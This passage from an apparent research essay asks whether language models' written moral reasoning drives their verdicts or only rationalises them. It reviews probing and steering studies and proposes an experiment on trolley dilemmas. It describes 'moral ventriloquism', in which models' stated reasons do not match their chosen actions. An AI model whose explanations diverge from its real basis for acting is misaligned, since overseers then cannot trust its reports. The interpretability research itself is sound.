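Garcia did not read hidden states, so the models may have computed partial results that they could not yet output as an answer. The findings still contrast clearly with those of Cox and colleagues, since replacing the reasoning with dots hardly changed the moral answers.

In another of Garcia's experiments, the reasoning steps were correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-3B followed the wrong line 63% of the time, two 7-billion-parameter models did so in at least 98% of cases, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so in 1%. If moral reasoning ends with "so pushing him is wrong", a smaller model may just copy that conclusion. Researchers should therefore remove such sentences before testing whether the argument affects the verdict, as Cox and colleagues tried to do in their misleading versions.

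### What difficulty predicts for moral questions

These results probably differ because the questions differed in difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on easier questions, probes can identify a model's final answer from the start of its reasoning, well before a reader of the text can. On a set of hard science questions, the answer becomes identifiable only gradually, both to probes and to a reader.

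*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found a similar pattern by altering models' reasoning. On easy questions, the models reached the correct answer despite the alterations, but on hard ones they followed the altered reasoning even when it was wrong. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation the analysis could explain, and the kind of alteration for 0.8%. Difficulty depends on the model, so a question that one model answers immediately may require another to reason.

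Many moral questions are easy in this sense. A model doesn't need intermediate steps to condemn mocking a crying child, and the footbridge dilemma probably appears many times in its training data. Its verdicts on such questions should be readable before it writes its reasoning and should seldom change, which fits Madur's finding that thinking mode changed at most 9% of verdicts. The same should be true of easy non-moral questions, such as whether an iPhone at Iwo Jima is an anachronism, so an early moral verdict is not evidence of a special process for moral intuition.

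Other moral questions are hard because the considerations conflict, not because they need calculation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' verdicts on everyday conflicts were least stable in ambiguous cases. The more a model's verdicts varied when it judged the same story repeatedly, the more often its verdict changed when the researchers reworded the story (correlations of 0.37 to 0.71). The experiments on arithmetic and science provide little evidence about such cases, where no sequence of steps leads to an agreed answer.

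A dilemma can also require calculation. Suppose pushing the man stops the trolley only if two independent events both happen, each with a probability of 0.5. The chance of success is 0.25, so pushing leads to 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.75 expected deaths, slightly fewer than the five deaths if the bystander does nothing. If each probability is 0.4, the chance of success is 0.16 and the expected deaths rise to 5.2, so pushing makes the outcome worse. A model may need several written steps to calculate the expected deaths, but it can recognise at once that pushing the man would kill someone.

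In this version, an objection to the push could appear before any reason in its favour, which would fit Greene's account of a fast deontological process and a slow utilitarian one. But a single process would produce the same order if one of its inputs took longer to compute. Researchers could test for this by stating the expected deaths in the prompt. If the order came only from the time needed to calculate them, it should disappear.

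### Frameworks that change along the way

If a model bases its verdict on its reasoning, the kinds of reasons it gives should affect the verdict. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tracked the ethical frameworks in the reasoning of GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model judged 1,200 situations in four set steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from several perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, another model divided 100 points among deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on agreements between people.

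The leading framework changed in 55% to 58% of transitions between consecutive steps, and stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of responses. This is still more consistent than choosing among the five frameworks at random, which would change the leading framework in 80% of transitions and keep it the same throughout in fewer than 1% of responses. The leading framework often had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis could count as a change. All three models leaned most toward utilitarianism in the third step, but the instruction to consider several perspectives may have encouraged them to weigh costs and benefits.

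Changes of framework were only weakly related to whether the final judgment was correct. Responses with a single leading framework agreed with the benchmarks 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those that changed at every step. In Llama, the responses that changed at every step agreed more often. Haidt's claim could explain the weak relationship, because a model with a settled verdict could take supporting reasons from any framework. But a model that considered several frameworks before settling on a verdict might produce the same result. Recording which verdict the model favoured at each step would help distinguish these explanations, but Huang and colleagues did not do this.

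Their smaller experiment with six OpenAI models suggests that the reasoning does affect some judgments. With the four-step format, accuracy was 60.8% when the models could use any framework and 53.4% when they had to use just one. However, telling a model to apply Kant's theory changes the question, so part of the drop may come from answers that are correct under that theory but were marked wrong.

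The team also trained probes to predict each step's mix of frameworks from the hidden state at the end of that step. The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama and 17 of 81 in Qwen, but many other layers did almost as well, including 25 in Llama. The probes' error was 17% to 22% lower than the error of a baseline given only the step number. The model had already written the step, so the probes may have detected its vocabulary, and they can't show whether the framework was present before the reasoning began.

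Steering had small and inconsistent effects. The team built a vector from the difference between responses that kept one framework and responses that switched frameworks, then added it while the models wrote. In Qwen, the accuracy advantage of the consistent responses grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points. In Llama, an advantage of 1.3 points became a disadvantage of 0.2. The steered models were compressed versions of the originals, which could account for changes this small. A separate analysis estimated that steering could reduce framework changes by at most 7% to 9%, but that analysis altered only stored hidden states and generated no text.

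*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model's moral reasons can be separate from its choices. Thirteen models nearly always wrote in the style of the most advanced stages in a well-known theory of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt. In some, the stated reasons did not match the chosen action, which the study calls "moral ventriloquism". The study examined only the text, so it can't show whether those models had chosen the action before writing the reasons.

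### Whether reasoning has components of its own

Even if written reasoning changes a verdict, the model might be using the same components it uses for an instant answer, with more text to work from. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that control how models reason. They tested smaller models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, using 500 tasks in logic, science, creative problem solving and similar areas. None of the tasks involved moral questions.

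GPT-4o labelled the parts of each response in which the model expressed uncertainty, tested an example or backtracked (abandoned one approach for another). The researchers built a steering vector for each behaviour from the hidden states just before and during those parts. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the behaviour more common and subtracting it made it less common. Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions.

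These vectors control what the model does next in its reasoning. After a model backtracks, the same components as before could evaluate the new line of argument, so the vectors are not evidence of a separate way of reaching a verdict. Venhoff and colleagues also measured how much of each behaviour appeared in the text, not its effect on the answer. To test that effect on moral verdicts, researchers could add the backtracking vector while a model considers a dilemma, and compare the results with those from a random vector that makes the reasoning equally long. If verdicts changed more often with the backtracking vector, reconsideration itself would be affecting them.

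In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) linked reasoned and instant answers more directly. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 25 tasks, again none of them moral. They stored the model's hidden states while it reasoned about a question, then copied each one into the last token of a prompt that asked for only the answer. Of the copied states, 17% led to the correct answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

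For each question, the researchers averaged the hidden states that had led to correct answers and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They then rotated the instant prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for its full written reasoning, and Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77%. The responses averaged only 19 tokens. But the comparison with written reasoning is not fair, because the researchers used the correct answers to sort the states, and the directions may partly contain those answers.

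The directions did not generalise across questions. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged them over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, no better than an ordinary instant answer. If reasoning worked by switching on a common deliberative mode at this point in the model, the average should have helped. Instead, each direction seems to carry information about its own question, which the later layers can turn into an answer without the written reasoning. This suggests that reasoning gives better input to a shared answering process. The test covered only late layers and a single token, so a separate deliberative process could exist elsewhere.

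### The missing test on moral dilemmas

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have read a model's verdict on a moral dilemma from its hidden state before the reasoning began. Cox and colleagues came closest with their questions about acceptable actions, but these rarely involved a conflict between following a rule and getting a better outcome. Huang and colleagues studied moral reasoning after the model had written it. The findings on tool use, arithmetic and backtracking may not carry over to moral verdicts.

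A test on dilemmas would have to account for reasoning that varies from run to run, even though the hidden state before it is essentially the same every time a model receives the same prompt. If a model accepts pushing the man in 14 of 20 runs, a prediction from that early state can be right in at most 70% of them. A probe should therefore predict how often the model accepts the harm rather than a single verdict.

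The most informative dilemmas are those where a model's instant and reasoned verdicts usually differ. Researchers could train a probe on the model's internal state before it writes any reasoning, using dilemmas where the two verdicts agree, then test it on dilemmas where they differ. If the probe predicts the instant verdict, the reasoning has overturned an early leaning. If it predicts the reasoned verdict, the early state already contained information that led to that verdict. If 5% of verdicts change between modes, 2,000 dilemmas would provide about 100 test cases.

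To test whether the reasoning matters, researchers could change the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens along the verdict direction, then let the model reason without editing any later tokens. Changing only the last token's state may not be enough, because Xu and Sun found that replacing it had little effect on a full answer. The researchers could then remove any sentence that states a conclusion from the reasoning, and combine each version of the reasoning with each version of the prompt's states. The table shows invented rates at which the model accepts the harm.

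| Prompt's hidden states | Reasoning | If the verdict depends on the reasoning | If the reasoning only justifies the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 20% | 20% |
| Changed | Original | 25% | 75% |
| Original | Written after the change | 75% | 25% |
| Changed | Written after the change | 80% | 80% |

Both hypotheses predict the same results in the first and last rows, so steering a model and seeing its reasoning and verdict change together can't show which hypothesis is correct. The middle rows can distinguish them because there the early state and the reasoning favour different verdicts. Haidt's claim predicts that the verdict will follow the early state.

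The experiment should include a chat model and a model trained to reason, because Cox and colleagues found such different results in the two. It should also use congruent and incongruent dilemmas, because the early state might determine a model's general reluctance to cause harm while the reasoning determines how much weight the model gives to outcomes.
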